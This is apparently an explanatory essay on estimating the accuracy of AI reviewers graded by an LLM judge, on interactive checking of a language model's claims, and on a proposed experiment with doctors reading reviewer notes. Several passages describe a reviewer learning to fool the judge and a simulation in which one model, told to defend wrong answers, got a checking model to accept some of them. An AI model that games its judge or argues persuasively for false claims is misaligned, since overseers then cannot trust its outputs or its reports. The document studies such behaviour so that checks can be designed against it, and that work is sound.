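A reviewer that is right 50% of the time would appear right 60% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time would appear right 84% of the time, so the judge makes the two look more alike than they are. If people have checked enough cases to establish both of the judge's error rates, the developer can reverse the calculation: (84% − 30%) / 0.6 = 90%. In one of the researchers' examples, narrowing the uncertainty to a range of ten percentage points takes about 200 human-checked cases.

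The 0.6 in this formula is the judge's accuracy on right answers plus its accuracy on wrong ones, minus one. This value can change with the model under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two small models. The value was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on just one of them can make the worse model look better. Developers who compare a one-figure reviewer with a two-figure reviewer should measure the judge's errors separately for each, because the notes will look different.

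These corrections fix an average over many files, but they don't make the judge's verdict on a particular file trustworthy or stop a reviewer from learning to fool the judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a checker would instead need a limit on how often it passes a false claim, whatever the other side writes.

In their method, a person questions a language model about a claim and carries out a series of checks. Let q be the highest chance that a properly executed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the checker executes it properly. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

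1 − c(1 − q)

With q at 20% and c at 90%, this expression is 28%, so a false claim would have at most a 0.28³ = 2.2% chance of passing three such checks. But if a cleverly worded note can always get past the judge, q is 100% and so is the expression. The note would then pass any number of checks, and passing them would not be evidence for the claim.

Extra checks can also lead a reviewer to reject true claims. If every badly executed check counted against the claim, a true claim would pass all three only 0.9³ = 73% of the time.

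Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations with a language model as the checker. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to hard science questions and accepted 7 of its 47 wrong first answers unchanged (15%). On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to the science questions, Haiku accepted it in 6–9% of runs, depending on the instructions. These rates are averages for particular questions and tactics, so they could be higher for a new kind of file or a more effective tactic.

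If an auditor picks one item at random from a complete list of 20 and compares it with the original records, a file with one faulty item has a 1 in 20 chance of being exposed, however well the reviewer writes, so each passed check is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a schedule with 100 requirements would need more than 300 passed checks to cut the risk of accepting a bad one to 5%. Checking every item is better for a short list. To test the result, the random check would have to be a call to the office that issued the passport.

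### Do readers catch more wrong results?

Even if both figures pass these tests, they are useful only if they help the person who signs. The following experiment would test whether they do, though nobody has run it yet. Each doctor decides on 24 renewal requests from past patients whose blood results are known. In six of these cases, the blood result was a reason to stop the drug. The doctors don't see the results, but they can renew the prescription, hold it, order a blood test or ask someone to repeat a step. Everyone sees the same files, and only the reviewer's note differs.

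| Group | What the note contains |
|---|---|
| Unlabelled | "Approved" and the procedural figure, without an explanation |
| Steps only | The procedural figure, labelled |
| Result only | The outcome figure, labelled |
| Both | Both figures, labelled |

Comparing only the first and last groups would not show whether doctors benefited from the labels, the information about outcomes or the separation of the two claims. If the "both" group does no better than the "result only" group, the procedural figure adds nothing to this decision. The figures must also be wrong as often as they would be in practice, because if every dangerous request carried an outcome figure of 40%, the experiment would test only whether doctors noticed the figure.

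The main measure is the share of the six wrong renewals that doctors stop, by holding the request or ordering a test. Doctors could stop all six by never renewing anything, so the researchers also have to count needless delays. Suppose the doctors with two figures miss two wrong renewals on average and delay nine right ones, while those with one figure miss three and delay two. If a wrong renewal is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, two figures are better, with a total harm of 49 against 62. If it is five times as bad, one figure is better, with a total harm of 17 against 19. The researchers should set this ratio before they see the data.

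They should also record what the doctors do about their doubts. The two figures are meant to help doctors decide whether to repeat a step or look for information outside the file, so doctors who see both should choose the right remedy more often. But they could also check less, as people did in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues when they saw a diagram full of figures. Asking the doctors at the end what each percentage referred to would show whether they had understood the note.

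To detect a rise in the share of wrong renewals caught from 50% to 60%, with the usual 80% chance of success, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² = 384

decisions on wrong renewals. At six per doctor, that is 64 doctors, if the decisions are independent. They won't be, because some doctors are more careful than others. With a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same doctor, the number doubles to 128 per group.

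Zhang and colleagues suggest useful precautions for a similar study of people checking a language model's claims. They would give all participants the same total time, including time spent looking for evidence, and randomly assign them to groups within each level of expertise. Without a time limit, a longer note could appear to help only because people spent longer on the file.

A laboratory test can't show what happens once doctors have read a thousand notes. To find out, a clinic would have to use the notes for several months and assign each doctor to one version, because a doctor who had seen both figures on some requests would read a single figure differently on others. The clinic would also need blood tests from a random sample of patients in each group, including patients whose renewals nobody had questioned.
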